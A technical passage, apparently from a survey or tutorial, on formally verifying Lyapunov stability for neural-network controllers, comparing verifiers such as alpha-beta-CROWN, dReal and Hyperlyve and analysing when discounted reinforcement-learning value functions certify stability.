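Zero loss on the samples shows only that the conditions hold at those states. Suppose a network's policy equals −tanh x except within 0.001 of x = 2, where a narrow spike makes it 2 − 1.2x. Every state in that interval then moves to 2 and stays there, so part of the supposed region of attraction never reaches zero. A thousand random samples from |x| ≤ 4.9 have about an 82% chance of missing the interval. A gradient search does little better, because the spike doesn't affect the slope outside it.

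Convergence in simulation also doesn't show that a trained V meets the Lyapunov conditions. When Li and colleagues skipped the second stage of their method, the simulated trajectories converged in every run on both the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, but a gradient search still found violations in every trained V. The policies may still have been sound, since another V might have met the conditions.

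For the twelve-state quadrotor, they simulated more than a million trajectories from the claimed region, and all of them converged. If the starts were uniformly distributed, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about three in a million fail. The simulations could still have missed a set of failing starts as large as a copy of the region shrunk to 35% of its width in every direction, because in twelve dimensions that copy has only about three millionths of the region's volume.

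## Verifying the Lyapunov conditions, and how the cost grows

A verifier has to rule out the violations that sampling can miss. In discrete time the decrease condition is the inequality

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) > 0,

and the verifier must prove it for every x in a box, apart from the equilibrium. It may return a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within its time limit. Verifiers differ in how they bound F, how they divide the box and which functions they accept.

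### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

In the one-neuron loop with V = x² and x > 0, V falls exactly when 0.2x − tanh x is negative. To prove that it is negative for 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 3, we can bound the two terms separately. On this interval, 0.2x is at most 0.6 and tanh x is at least tanh 0.5 = 0.462, so the expression is at most 0.138. Because this upper bound is positive, it doesn't prove that the expression is negative. Branch-and-bound then splits the interval and recomputes the bounds on each part.

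| Interval | Largest 0.2x | Smallest tanh x | Bound | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.600 | 0.462 | 0.138 | no answer |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.300 | 0.462 | −0.162 | proved |
| 1.5 to 3 | 0.600 | 0.905 | −0.305 | proved |

The first bound is loose because it evaluates 0.2x at x = 3 and tanh x at x = 0.5, although x cannot have both values at once. Bounds that keep x as a variable avoid this. For positive x, tanh curves downwards, so on this interval it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, 0.213x + 0.356. The expression is therefore at most −0.013x − 0.356, which stays below −0.36, so the condition holds on the whole interval without splitting it. Between 0.001 and 4.9, the straight-line bound needs only one piece, compared with at least six for separate bounds.

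The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN automates the second calculation. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it treats F as a computation graph, a network of elementary operations that can include the plant, the policy and V. The program replaces each operation with linear lower and upper bounds, valid for the range of inputs that can reach it. Combining these bounds gives F(x) ≥ a·x + b on the box. The minimum of a·x + b is easy to find because it occurs where each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and the others are at their upper ends. If this minimum is positive, the condition holds on the box. Otherwise the program splits the box.

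For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from −1 to 1, the upper bound is the line (z + 1)/2. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the program adjusts α to tighten the final result. It can also split on a unit instead of a coordinate, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. The β in the program's name refers to how it includes these constraints in the bounds. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

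### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver looks for a violation, a state in the region with F(x) ≤ 0. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds. The solver dReal accepts nonlinear functions such as sine and tanh directly. It divides the region into boxes and discards those where interval bounds rule out a violation. Wei and colleagues point out that dReal bounds only the values of functions, not their derivatives, and does not use graphics processors.

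When dReal reports no solution, it proves that no state violates the condition. Its other answer means only that a solution exists once the inequalities are relaxed by a small tolerance δ, so the reported state may be a false alarm. False alarms are unavoidable near the equilibrium. In the one-neuron loop, 0.2x − tanh x is about −0.8x for small x, so with δ = 0.001, every x below 0.00125 can be reported as a violation. If we write the condition in terms of V = x², the change in V is about −0.96x², and false alarms extend to x = 0.032, about 26 times as far.

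### Mixed-integer programming

If the plant, the policy and V are all piecewise linear, a mixed-integer program can find the state at which V rises most. Suppose a ReLU unit has input z between L < 0 and U > 0. Its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. With a = 0, these constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. With a = 1, they force y = z and z ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and the solver either proves that V always falls or returns the worst violation.

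Each unit that can switch within the region needs its own variable a, so 50 such units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. The solver avoids trying them all by first letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easily solved linear program. For L = −1 and U = 1, this relaxation gives y ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same upper line as in bound propagation. The solver then branches on the variables whose values are not whole numbers. A pendulum's sine or a tanh unit does not fit this encoding, so the analyst must replace it with a piecewise-linear approximation and bound the error.

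### Enumerating the linear regions of V

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. It divides the state space into polytopes (regions with flat sides), and on each one its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates. Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues describe in a preprint, lists all these regions and checks continuous-time Lyapunov conditions on each.

1. V must be zero at the equilibrium.
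2. V must be positive at every other corner of every region. An affine function takes its smallest value over a polytope at a corner, so this check covers the whole region.
3. On each region ∇V is constant, so V̇ = ∇V·f(x) is nonlinear only through f. Branch-and-bound then proves that it is negative.

We can carry out these steps by hand for the textbook system in the sum-of-squares example, ẋ₁ = −6x₁ + 2x₂ and ẋ₂ = 2x₁ − 6x₂ − 2x₂³. We use V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which four ReLU units can represent exactly. Its regions are the four quadrants. Where both coordinates are positive, ∇V = (1, 1) and V̇ = −4x₁ − 4x₂ − 2x₂³. Where x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, ∇V = (−1, 1) and V̇ = 8x₁ − 8x₂ − 2x₂³. Both expressions for V̇ are negative in their quadrants, and the other two quadrants follow by symmetry.

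Hyperlyve finds the regions of a larger network by starting in one region and crossing each of its flat sides in turn. Crossing a side switches one or more units on or off, and Hyperlyve solves a small linear program to check whether the new pattern of active units corresponds to a region with an interior. It works layer by layer. Regions of the second layer subdivide those of the first, so separate processors can work on different first-layer regions without coordination.

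Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve enumerates a network's regions "over 150-times faster" than competing tools. That ratio comes from one collision-avoidance network with five inputs, where Hyperlyve took 8.0 seconds and its two competitors took 350 and 1,212 seconds. On three of the smaller networks, a competitor was faster. On the largest network, with eight inputs and 6.4 million regions, Hyperlyve finished in under 16 minutes, while both competitors reached the one-hour limit.

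### The hole at the equilibrium

Splitting the region into smaller pieces cannot prove a strict inequality on a piece that contains the equilibrium. On the interval from 0 to b, the separate bounds for the one-neuron loop give 0.2b − tanh 0 = 0.2b, which is positive however small b is. The linear bound is tighter but still equals zero at x = 0. Verifiers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or allow a small violation everywhere.

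The second choice needs care because if the verifier proves only that V(next) < V(now) + ε, V could rise by almost ε at every step forever. The tutorial's code adds a further margin by checking that V(next) ≤ 0.9·V(now) + 10⁻⁶. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, as long as the trajectory stays in the checked region. For V = x², this is about 0.003 from the equilibrium.

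If we exclude a ball of radius h around the equilibrium from the verification, trajectories may end farther than h from the equilibrium. In continuous time, they end in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball. Wei and colleagues use upper and lower bounds on V in terms of ‖x‖ to bound the final distance. For a PLNet with μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, excluding a ball of radius h guarantees only that the state ends within 4h of the equilibrium.

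Linearisation can cover the small hole that branch-and-bound leaves around the origin. In the one-neuron loop, x − tanh x is at most x³/3 for positive x, so the next state is at most (0.2 + x²/3)x, which is less than x whenever x is below 1.54. Branch-and-bound covers everything from the hole up to 4.9, so the two methods together prove convergence from the whole interval.

With several state variables, the quadratic function from the linearisation also covers the unverified hole around zero. For the damped pendulum, its certified set V < 1.85 contains every state within 1.01 of zero. Verifying a PLNet outside a hole of radius 0.25 proves that the state comes within 1.0 of zero, and the quadratic function proves that it converges to zero from there.

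Piecewise-affine certificates can leave smaller unverified holes around the equilibrium. Near it, their rate of decrease is proportional to the distance, while that of a smooth V is proportional to the distance squared, so rounding errors hide the decrease of a smooth V farther from the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues give another reason, that Hyperlyve has to bound only f rather than V and f together. They leave a hole of radius 10⁻⁶ open, but a finite check could close it. Near zero, each region where V is affine is a cone. If f has the linear part Ax, it is enough that ∇V·Ax is negative along every edge of every cone and that the remainder of f is too small to cancel it within the hole.

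### Hyperlyve against three other tools

Yarbrough and colleagues timed Hyperlyve against three other tools that train a candidate Lyapunov function and verify it. Fossil searches for polynomial functions and checks them with dReal. LyZNet also uses dReal, and the two-stage method based on Zubov's equation uses alpha-beta-CROWN. Each time below is the average in seconds over the runs that converged, with a limit of one hour per run.

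| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage Zubov method | Hyperlyve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, with x and y within 10 | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
| The same, with x within 100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 |
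| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 3.1 | timeout | not run | 6 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |
| Excluded radius | | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻² | about 0.1, rescaled | 10⁻⁶ |

The step to ten states is less impressive than it looks, because the epidemic model has a special structure. Each state variable is the infected fraction at one node of a network, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the linearisation at zero is asymptotically stable, there are positive weights cᵢ for which V = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ is a Lyapunov function on the whole box [0, 1]ⁿ. A linear program finds these weights easily, even with hundreds of nodes. The Lorenz system is not chaotic with the constants in this test, and V = x²/10 + y² + z² proves its stability in a few lines.

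The robot arm is the hardest case in the table. Although it has only four states, Hyperlyve needed 53 minutes, close to the limit. Most of that time went into training and repeated checks. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds to verify the finished V once, while alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, Vibecheck, each ran for an hour on the same network without an answer. On the Lorenz system, however, Vibecheck was slightly faster, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

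Hyperlyve also returns a counterexample from every region that fails. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, it returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds. The other two verifiers each stopped at the first one, after about two seconds. The extra counterexamples give the next round of training more data.

### From the box to a region of attraction

Fossil and Hyperlyve certify the Lyapunov conditions on a given box, whereas LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude from the conditions that the system converges from every point in the box, and they count the larger certified volume as an advantage. But convergence from every point doesn't follow unless the box is forward-invariant, which Hyperlyve does not check.

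The first system in the table shows how much difference this makes. By the earlier formula for its solution, |x| peaks at |x(0)|·e^(y−1)/y on a trajectory that starts at height y > 1. A trajectory starting at y = 10 therefore stays in the box only if |x(0)| is below about 0.012. Across all heights, the starting points whose trajectories stay in the box make up 65% of it. No forward-invariant set inside the box can be larger than that, so neither can a region certified by a sublevel set of V. Trajectories from the other 35% leave the box and return, which we know from the logarithmic Lyapunov function because it works on the whole plane.

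The step is correct for the epidemic model. An infected fraction that reaches 1 can only fall, and one that reaches 0 cannot become negative, so no trajectory leaves the box.

In general, we can repair the argument with little extra computation, because Hyperlyve already computes the corners of every region. The lowest value of V on the boundary of the box occurs at one of these corners, and the part of the box where V is below that value is forward-invariant. The comparison with LyZNet and the two-stage method should use the volume of this smaller set.

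The preprint's proof also has a gap at the borders between regions. It requires V̇ < 0 only inside the regions, and rules out a trajectory circling forever along the borders on the grounds that it would have to turn sharp corners. But with four or more state variables, a smooth closed curve without corners can fit inside a single flat border. The program's check closes this gap when its bounds are strictly negative on the borders as well as inside the regions.

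### The 2025 verification competition

An annual competition compares verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN came first of seven tools. They observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors.

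One Lyapunov stability benchmark uses a planar quadrotor with six states. Each task is to check the Lyapunov condition on a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ around the equilibrium. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the condition in 68 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 12. Its developers had proposed the benchmark, and the published results list no other tool for it, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how verifiers compare.

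This benchmark models the quadrotor as a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the equations of motion without trigonometric functions. A proof therefore applies only to this approximation. Extending it to the equations requires a bound e on the difference between the next states that the network and the equations predict, and a bound L on the slope of V. V then also decreases under the equations wherever the verified decrease exceeds L·e. This gives ultimate boundedness at best, as with any model that is slightly wrong at the equilibrium.

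A second benchmark, with 12 tasks for comparing tools, tests forward invariance and state constraints for control systems with two to six states.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Four tools found all six counterexamples, but only two completed all six proofs, since a proof has to account for every state and a counterexample needs only one bad state.

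Verifiers can also have bugs. In another benchmark from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, each of the 50 tasks contains a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. In the long term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

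### How the cost grows with dimension

A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points for a system with two state variables and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, which has twelve. A computer checking a billion points a second would finish the smaller grid almost instantly but would need about 32 million years for the larger one.

Checking a function at grid points proves something about the states between them only if we also know how fast the function can change. In the one-neuron loop, the slope of 0.2x − tanh x never exceeds 0.8 in magnitude. If we divide the interval from 0.5 to 3 into three equal parts and check their midpoints, every state is within 0.417 of a checked one, so the expression can be at most 0.334 higher than at the nearest midpoint. Its values at the midpoints are −0.54, −0.59 and −0.47, so it is negative on the whole interval. In twelve dimensions, even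 three points per axis would require 531,441 checks.

Branch-and-bound uses large pieces where V falls steeply and small ones only where the margin is thin. This greatly reduces the number of pieces, but halving a box along every axis still produces 4 pieces in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. Thin margins are unavoidable near the equilibrium and near the edge of the region of attraction.

Tighter bounds slow the growth further, though the number of pieces still rises exponentially with dimension. On a piece of width w, the error of a bound shrinks in proportion to w if it uses only function values, to w² if it also uses a bound on second derivatives, and to w³ with third derivatives. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 10⁻⁴ in four dimensions takes 10¹⁶ pieces with function values alone, 10⁸ with second derivatives, and about 200,000 with third derivatives. Wei and colleagues use second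 and third derivatives for this reason.

Enumeration also becomes harder as the dimension rises, because the network can have many more regions to check. A single layer of 30 ReLU units can divide a plane into up to 466 regions and a ten-dimensional space into up to 53 million. Trained certificates may have far fewer. Hyperlyve's network for the ten-state epidemic model had 107.

### What theory says about the worst case

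Better software cannot remove the growth entirely, at least in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues claim that checking a piecewise-affine certificate is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if we can check a proposed counterexample in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time on some inputs.

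The claim covers two tasks. The first is checking that a ReLU network is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere in a given polytope, and the second is checking that it decreases along given dynamics. For the second task, the preprint starts from a known hard problem, deciding whether a quadratic function is nonnegative anywhere in a polytope. It then builds dynamics for which V̇ equals that function on one region of V. The task would therefore remain hard even if we already had the list of regions. However, the proof specifies V only on that region and does not construct a V that is positive on the whole domain, so this part needs more work before we can rely on it.

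In 2012, Amir Ali Ahmadi proved that deciding whether zero is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard for systems whose equations are homogeneous polynomials of degree three. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the coefficients are small whole numbers. The result applies to every method, whether or not it uses a Lyapunov function. Three is the lowest degree at which the problem is hard. At degree one, the eigenvalue test gives the answer quickly. At degree two, zero is never asymptotically stable, because every trajectory that approaches it has a mirror image that moves away.

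Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for saturated linear systems, x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k)), where σ clips each coordinate to [−1, 1]. This means no algorithm can decide stability correctly for every matrix A of every size. Two ReLU units compute each clipped coordinate exactly, since σ(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, so the result also covers simple recurrent neural networks. Restricting the states to a bounded region does not make the problem decidable, because after one step every state already lies in the cube between −1 and 1.

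Stability is undecidable for these systems, but given enough time, a mixed-integer program can always determine whether a given piecewise-affine V satisfies the decrease condition on a bounded box. The difficulty is finding V. If a counterexample-guided loop has run for a week without success, there is no general rule for deciding whether to continue.

### Subsystems, reduced models and structure

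If a large system consists of weakly connected parts, we can verify each part separately and then bound the effect of the connections. Suppose twelve one-neuron loops disturb one another, and the combined influence on each is at most 0.05 times the largest |xⱼ| among the others. Let s be the largest |xᵢ| at the current step. At the next step, no coordinate exceeds 1.2s − tanh s + 0.05s in magnitude, which is less than s for every positive s below 3.997. So V = max |xᵢ| falls, and the region of attraction contains the twelve-dimensional cube where every |xᵢ| < 3.997. To prove this, we only need to check an inequality in one variable, instead of checking the grid of 10²⁴ points.

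This is a small-gain argument, so it fails when the parts interact strongly. It also ignores the signs of the interactions. For example, if one loop receives 0.9 times a second loop's state and the second receives −0.9 times the first's, the eigenvalues at zero are 0.2 ± 0.9i. Their magnitude is 0.92, so the pair is asymptotically stable. The decomposition uses only the magnitude of the coupling, 0.9, and cannot prove stability because 0.2 + 0.9 is greater than 1.

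A single neural policy that reads the whole state couples all parts of the plant, even if they are otherwise separate. We would then have to bound how strongly each action depends on distant states, or train the policy to use only local ones. A quadrotor is also hard to decompose for physical reasons, because it has to tilt to move sideways.

We can also leave out state variables that settle quickly. The one-neuron model does this by assuming that the motor delivers the commanded force at once. Suppose instead that the motor closes only a fraction p of the gap between its present force and the command at each step. The loop then has two states, and its eigenvalues at zero have magnitude below 1 only if p exceeds 1/6. A proof for the one-state model therefore holds for a fast motor but not for one with p = 0.1. To use a reduced model safely, we need to bound the effect of the omitted variables,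 which we can treat as a disturbance.

Some kinds of structure help much more than others. Symmetry under a change of sign halves the region to check, which makes little difference when there are 10²⁴ points. The positive weights in the epidemic model remove the exponential growth, and the Lyapunov equation does the same for linear systems. Hyperlyve exploits the structure of V but still has to run branch-and-bound on f.

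Where none of this works, sampling can still support a statistical claim, which covers most starting states rather than all of them.

### Policies that act on camera images

A policy that uses a camera maps images to actions, so the closed loop includes the process that turns a state into an image. A verifier needs a formula for that process, and nobody has an exact one for a real scene. Letting the image vary freely doesn't help, because most combinations of input values don't look like anything the camera could see. The largest image classifier in the 2025 competition takes 150,528 of these values. The proofs for that classifier show that its label stays the same under small changes to particular images, but they don't cover a closed loop.

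One way around this is to train a second network to imitate the camera. A competition benchmark uses this approach for an aircraft moving at a steady speed on a taxiway. A generative network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that describe variations in the surroundings, and produces an image. The controller turns the image into a steering command. Each task checks that the command stays close to a linear approximation on part of the state space. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 tasks, proving 59 and finding one counterexample. These results are a useful step towards a closed-loop proof, but they hold only for images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a vehicle on the taxiway if the generator never produces one.

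Another benchmark uses images projected from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms instead of the generator. Each task is to check whether a classifier's label stays the same when the camera moves by up to about 0.01 millimetres or turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement and ten degrees of rotation in pieces of that size would take about a billion checks, for only two of the camera's six degrees of freedom.

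A single image also does not show speed, so a policy that estimates speed from images must store information from earlier ones. This memory becomes part of the closed loop's state. If it holds 64 numbers and the drone has 12 state variables, the closed loop has 76, and the Lyapunov function has to depend on all of them.

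## Proving stability for policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize total reward or, equivalently, minimize total cost over many steps. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function, which gives the total future cost from each state. If the cost of a step is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, the value function is too, as a Lyapunov function must be. A stability proof must still show that the value function decreases along trajectories.

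### The value function as a certificate

Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of one step and γ the discount factor. For a policy π and a start x₀ = x, the value function is

J(x) = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the value function at the next state x⁺, which gives the Bellman equation:

J(x) = ℓ(x, π(x)) + γJ(x⁺).

Without discounting, γ = 1 and J(x⁺) − J(x) = −ℓ(x, π(x)). J therefore falls at each step by the cost of that step, as Vernade and colleagues point out for linear plants with quadratic costs. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a proof that the undiscounted value function of any deterministic policy, optimal or not, is a Lyapunov function under conditions on the cost and on J. One of these conditions, that J is finite, is hard to check, and assuming it, as with the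 integral in Zubov's method, means assuming much of what we want to prove.

With γ below 1, the Bellman equation gives

J(x⁺) − J(x) = −[ℓ(x, π(x)) − (1 − γ)J(x)]/γ,

so J falls exactly when the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). For γ = 0.99, the present step must account for more than 1% of the discounted total. A state that is cheap now and expensive later can fail this test. If the cost depends mostly on position, a car passing its destination at high speed is in such a state.

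Discounting can make a policy's cost finite even when the policy does not stabilise the plant. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) gives this as a reason to discount, because an algorithm that improves a policy step by step can then start from such a policy. For example, under the policy u(k) = −0.95x(k), the state of the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) grows by 5% a step, so the undiscounted quadratic cost is infinite. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each term of the cost is 0.9 × 1.05² ≈ 0.992 times the one before, so the sum is finite.

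### An optimal policy that lets the state grow

Discounting can also make the best policy unstable. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues studied this problem in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2017). Later papers reuse their example, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with cost x² + u², which we can solve by hand.

1. Try J(x) = Px². The best action minimises x² + u² + γP(2x + u)², which gives u = −2γP/(1 + γP)·x.
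2. The next state is then 2x/(1 + γP), so the loop is asymptotically stable exactly when γP exceeds 1.
3. Substituting the action into the Bellman equation gives γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0. At γ = 1/3 the positive solution is P = 3, so γP = 1. Since γP rises with γ, the loop is stable only for γ above 1/3.

| Discount factor | Optimal action | Next state | Value function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38x | 2.24x² |
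| 0.3 | −0.92x | 1.08x | 2.84x² |
| 1/3 | −x | x | 3x² |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72x | 3.56x² |
| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38x | 4.24x² |

At γ = 0.3, a displacement grows tenfold in 30 steps under the optimal policy. This growth hardly affects the objective, because the weight on step 30 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The policy u = −1.05x shrinks the state by 5% a step and gives an objective value of 2.88x², only 1.5% above the minimum. Minimising the objective does not favour this policy unless we require stability separately.

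*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discounted value function is a Lyapunov function for a different system, whose state is multiplied by an extra √γ at every step. At γ = 0.3, that system's state shrinks to 0.59 of its size at each step, while the real loop's state grows.

The threshold depends on how often the controller acts, and it can rise from 1/3 to above 0.99, a discount factor practitioners often use. Take the unstable plant ẋ = x + u, with cost x² + u² and a controller that acts N times a second, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + (x(k) + u(k))/N. The same calculation gives a threshold of N/(N + 2). At 20 actions a second the threshold is 0.909, so the optimal policy for γ = 0.99 is stable. At 200 it is 0.9901, and the optimal policy for γ = 0.99 is slightly unstable. At 1,000 it is 0.998, and that policy lets a displacement grow about 2.4-fold every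 second. A controller that acts more often needs a discount factor closer to 1 to account for costs over the same length of time.

### How much the tests based on the value function miss

For general nonlinear plants, Postoyan and colleagues proved that, under assumptions on the plant and the cost, for any bounded set of initial states and any neighbourhood of the target, a discount factor close enough to 1 brings trajectories from that set into that neighbourhood. They obtained stronger properties under stronger assumptions. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives sufficient conditions for asymptotic stability.

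For linear plants, the standard certificate adds a quadratic term to J and computes a discount factor above which the sum must fall. In the scalar example it proves stability only for γ above 0.809. The gap comes from bounds that simplify the test:

- The test replaces J by the larger undiscounted value function, 4.24x².
- It counts only the x² part of the cost and ignores u².
- It drops a factor of 1/γ that would help.

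J then decreases if 4.24(1 − γ)/γ < 1, which requires γ > 0.809. Using the true J and the exact factor lowers this threshold to 0.75, and including u² lowers it to exactly 1/3. With one state variable, J = Px² is a Lyapunov function whenever the loop is stable.

With more state variables, J can fail even if the loop is stable. De Brusse and colleagues give a two-state plant whose eigenvalues both have magnitude 0.97, so it decays without control. The optimal loop is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable on either side. At γ = 0 the policy does nothing and the plant settles on its own. In the unstable range, the policy reduces the cost of the next few steps in a way that makes later displacements grow.

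J is a Lyapunov function for this plant only when γ is about 0.97 or more. A new test by de Brusse and colleagues, which uses J without requiring it to fall, proves stability for γ from 0.30 upward. They also give an exact condition, which is that adding some quadratic term to γJ produces a Lyapunov function. The condition is exact because the term can be any quadratic, but the search then covers every quadratic function and depends little on J. If we know the plant's matrices, computing the eigenvalues is easier. Tests based on J are meant for cases where we have learned J from data.

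If the optimal policy is unstable, we can raise the discount factor or look for a nearby stable policy. De Brusse and colleagues look for a stable policy with convex programs, and with a version of policy iteration that keeps every intermediate policy stable.

### Decrease on average over several steps

An underpowered pendulum has to swing back and forth before it can reach the upright position, so a function that roughly measures distance from upright will rise on the way. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, allow such rises. They look for a function V, a number of steps M and nonnegative weights σ₁ to σ_M, with an average of at least 1, such that

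[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)]/M < V(x)

for every state x except the equilibrium, where x₁ to x_M are the next M states. At least one of these states must have a lower V than x, since otherwise the left-hand side would be at least V(x). Starting again from that state gives a sequence of falling values, never more than M steps apart. Between them the state can move away, but only so far if the dynamics and policy have bounded slopes. If one step can increase the distance from zero by at most 20%, then 14 steps can increase it at most 12.8-fold.

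In the system x₁⁺ = 2x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.3x₁ with V = x₁² + x₂², the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.6), so V goes from 1 to 4 to 0.36. The ordinary decrease condition fails on the first step, but two steps always multiply V by 0.36. The two-step condition therefore holds with weights 0 and 2, and also with 0.1 and 1.9.

If the weights are constant with an average of 1, this condition is an ordinary decrease condition for another function. With two steps, let W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x⁺). Its one-step change is [σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂)]/2 − V(x), which the two-step condition makes negative. In the example with weights 0 and 2, W is 1.09x₁² + 5x₂². The multi-step condition is useful in practice because a simple V can work where an ordinary Lyapunov function would need a more complicated shape.

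(An appendix by Long and colleagues gives a different formula for such a W, which fails in this example. With weights 0.1 and 1.9 it requires a coefficient below 0.05 on V(x⁺), and from (0, 1) that W rises from less than 1.2 to more than 4.)

For the scalar example, Long and colleagues report that two steps with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lower the certified threshold from 0.809 to 0.623, and that more steps bring it closer to 1/3. The loop is stable above 0.623, but the matrix inequalities they print do not prove it. One unknown matrix, S₂, appears with a sign that makes its inequality easier to satisfy as S₂ grows. With weights 0.2 and 1.8 and S₀ = 0.01, S₁ = 1, S₂ = 100 and ϖ = 1, all the inequalities hold, and the theorem would imply that the loop is stable for every γ above 0.081. But at γ = 0.2, the state grows by 38% a step. The improvement to 0.623 should therefore not count as a proved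 bound, although the multi-step definition does not depend on these inequalities.

### Tests on trained policies

For policies already trained by reinforcement learning, Long and colleagues build V from three parts: the critic's J, shifted to be zero at the target; a new network that corrects J; and a small multiple of ‖x‖². Another network outputs the weights σ at each state. Training penalises violations of the multi-step condition along simulated trajectories.

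The experiments used two tasks in which the policy must swing a pole upright and hold it there. In the first, the pole turns about a fixed pivot, and the state is its angle and angular speed. In the second, the pole is attached to a cart, and the state also includes the cart's position and speed. The policies came from PPO and SAC, two widely used algorithms, and from TD-MPC, which learns a model and plans with it.

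| Task | Algorithms | Steps M | Excluded radius | States tested | Condition held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum swing-up | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

PPO is missing from the second row because its policy failed to stabilise the cart-pole from some starting states. Training the certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and 4 hours for the cart-pole on one graphics card.

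These results come from sampled states, and no verifier checked the states between them. If the samples were independent and uniform, then with 95% confidence the condition fails on at most about 0.03% of the pendulum's states and at most 0.0003% of the cart-pole's.

A continuous policy can, at best, bring the pendulum to rest upright from almost all starting states. Suppose pendulums at rest at every angle all start at once under the same policy. Their states form a loop that winds once around the circle of angles. A continuous policy keeps neighbouring pendulums next to each other, so the loop cannot break. An unbroken loop around the circle cannot shrink to the single upright position, so at least one pendulum never settles there. If the policy stabilises every pendulum that comes close to upright, the multi-step condition must fail at some state farther away. Such states may fill very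 little of the space, so 10,000 random samples can easily miss them.

Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only for policies they trained together with V. For these proofs, they fixed the weights in advance, used at most three steps and checked the condition with the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. The controllers had only eight units in each layer.

| System | States | Certified volume, one step | Two steps | Three steps | Share of box, one to three steps |
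| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 7% to 16% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 61% to 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 | 3.8% to 4.2% |

The region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two. Verification takes longer with more steps because the bounds pass through the plant and policy several times. The certified region is also no longer forward-invariant. With three steps, a trajectory can leave it for up to two steps in a row. The verifier checks that the trajectory stays inside the larger box, but this proof does not rule out a collision with a wall just outside the certified region.

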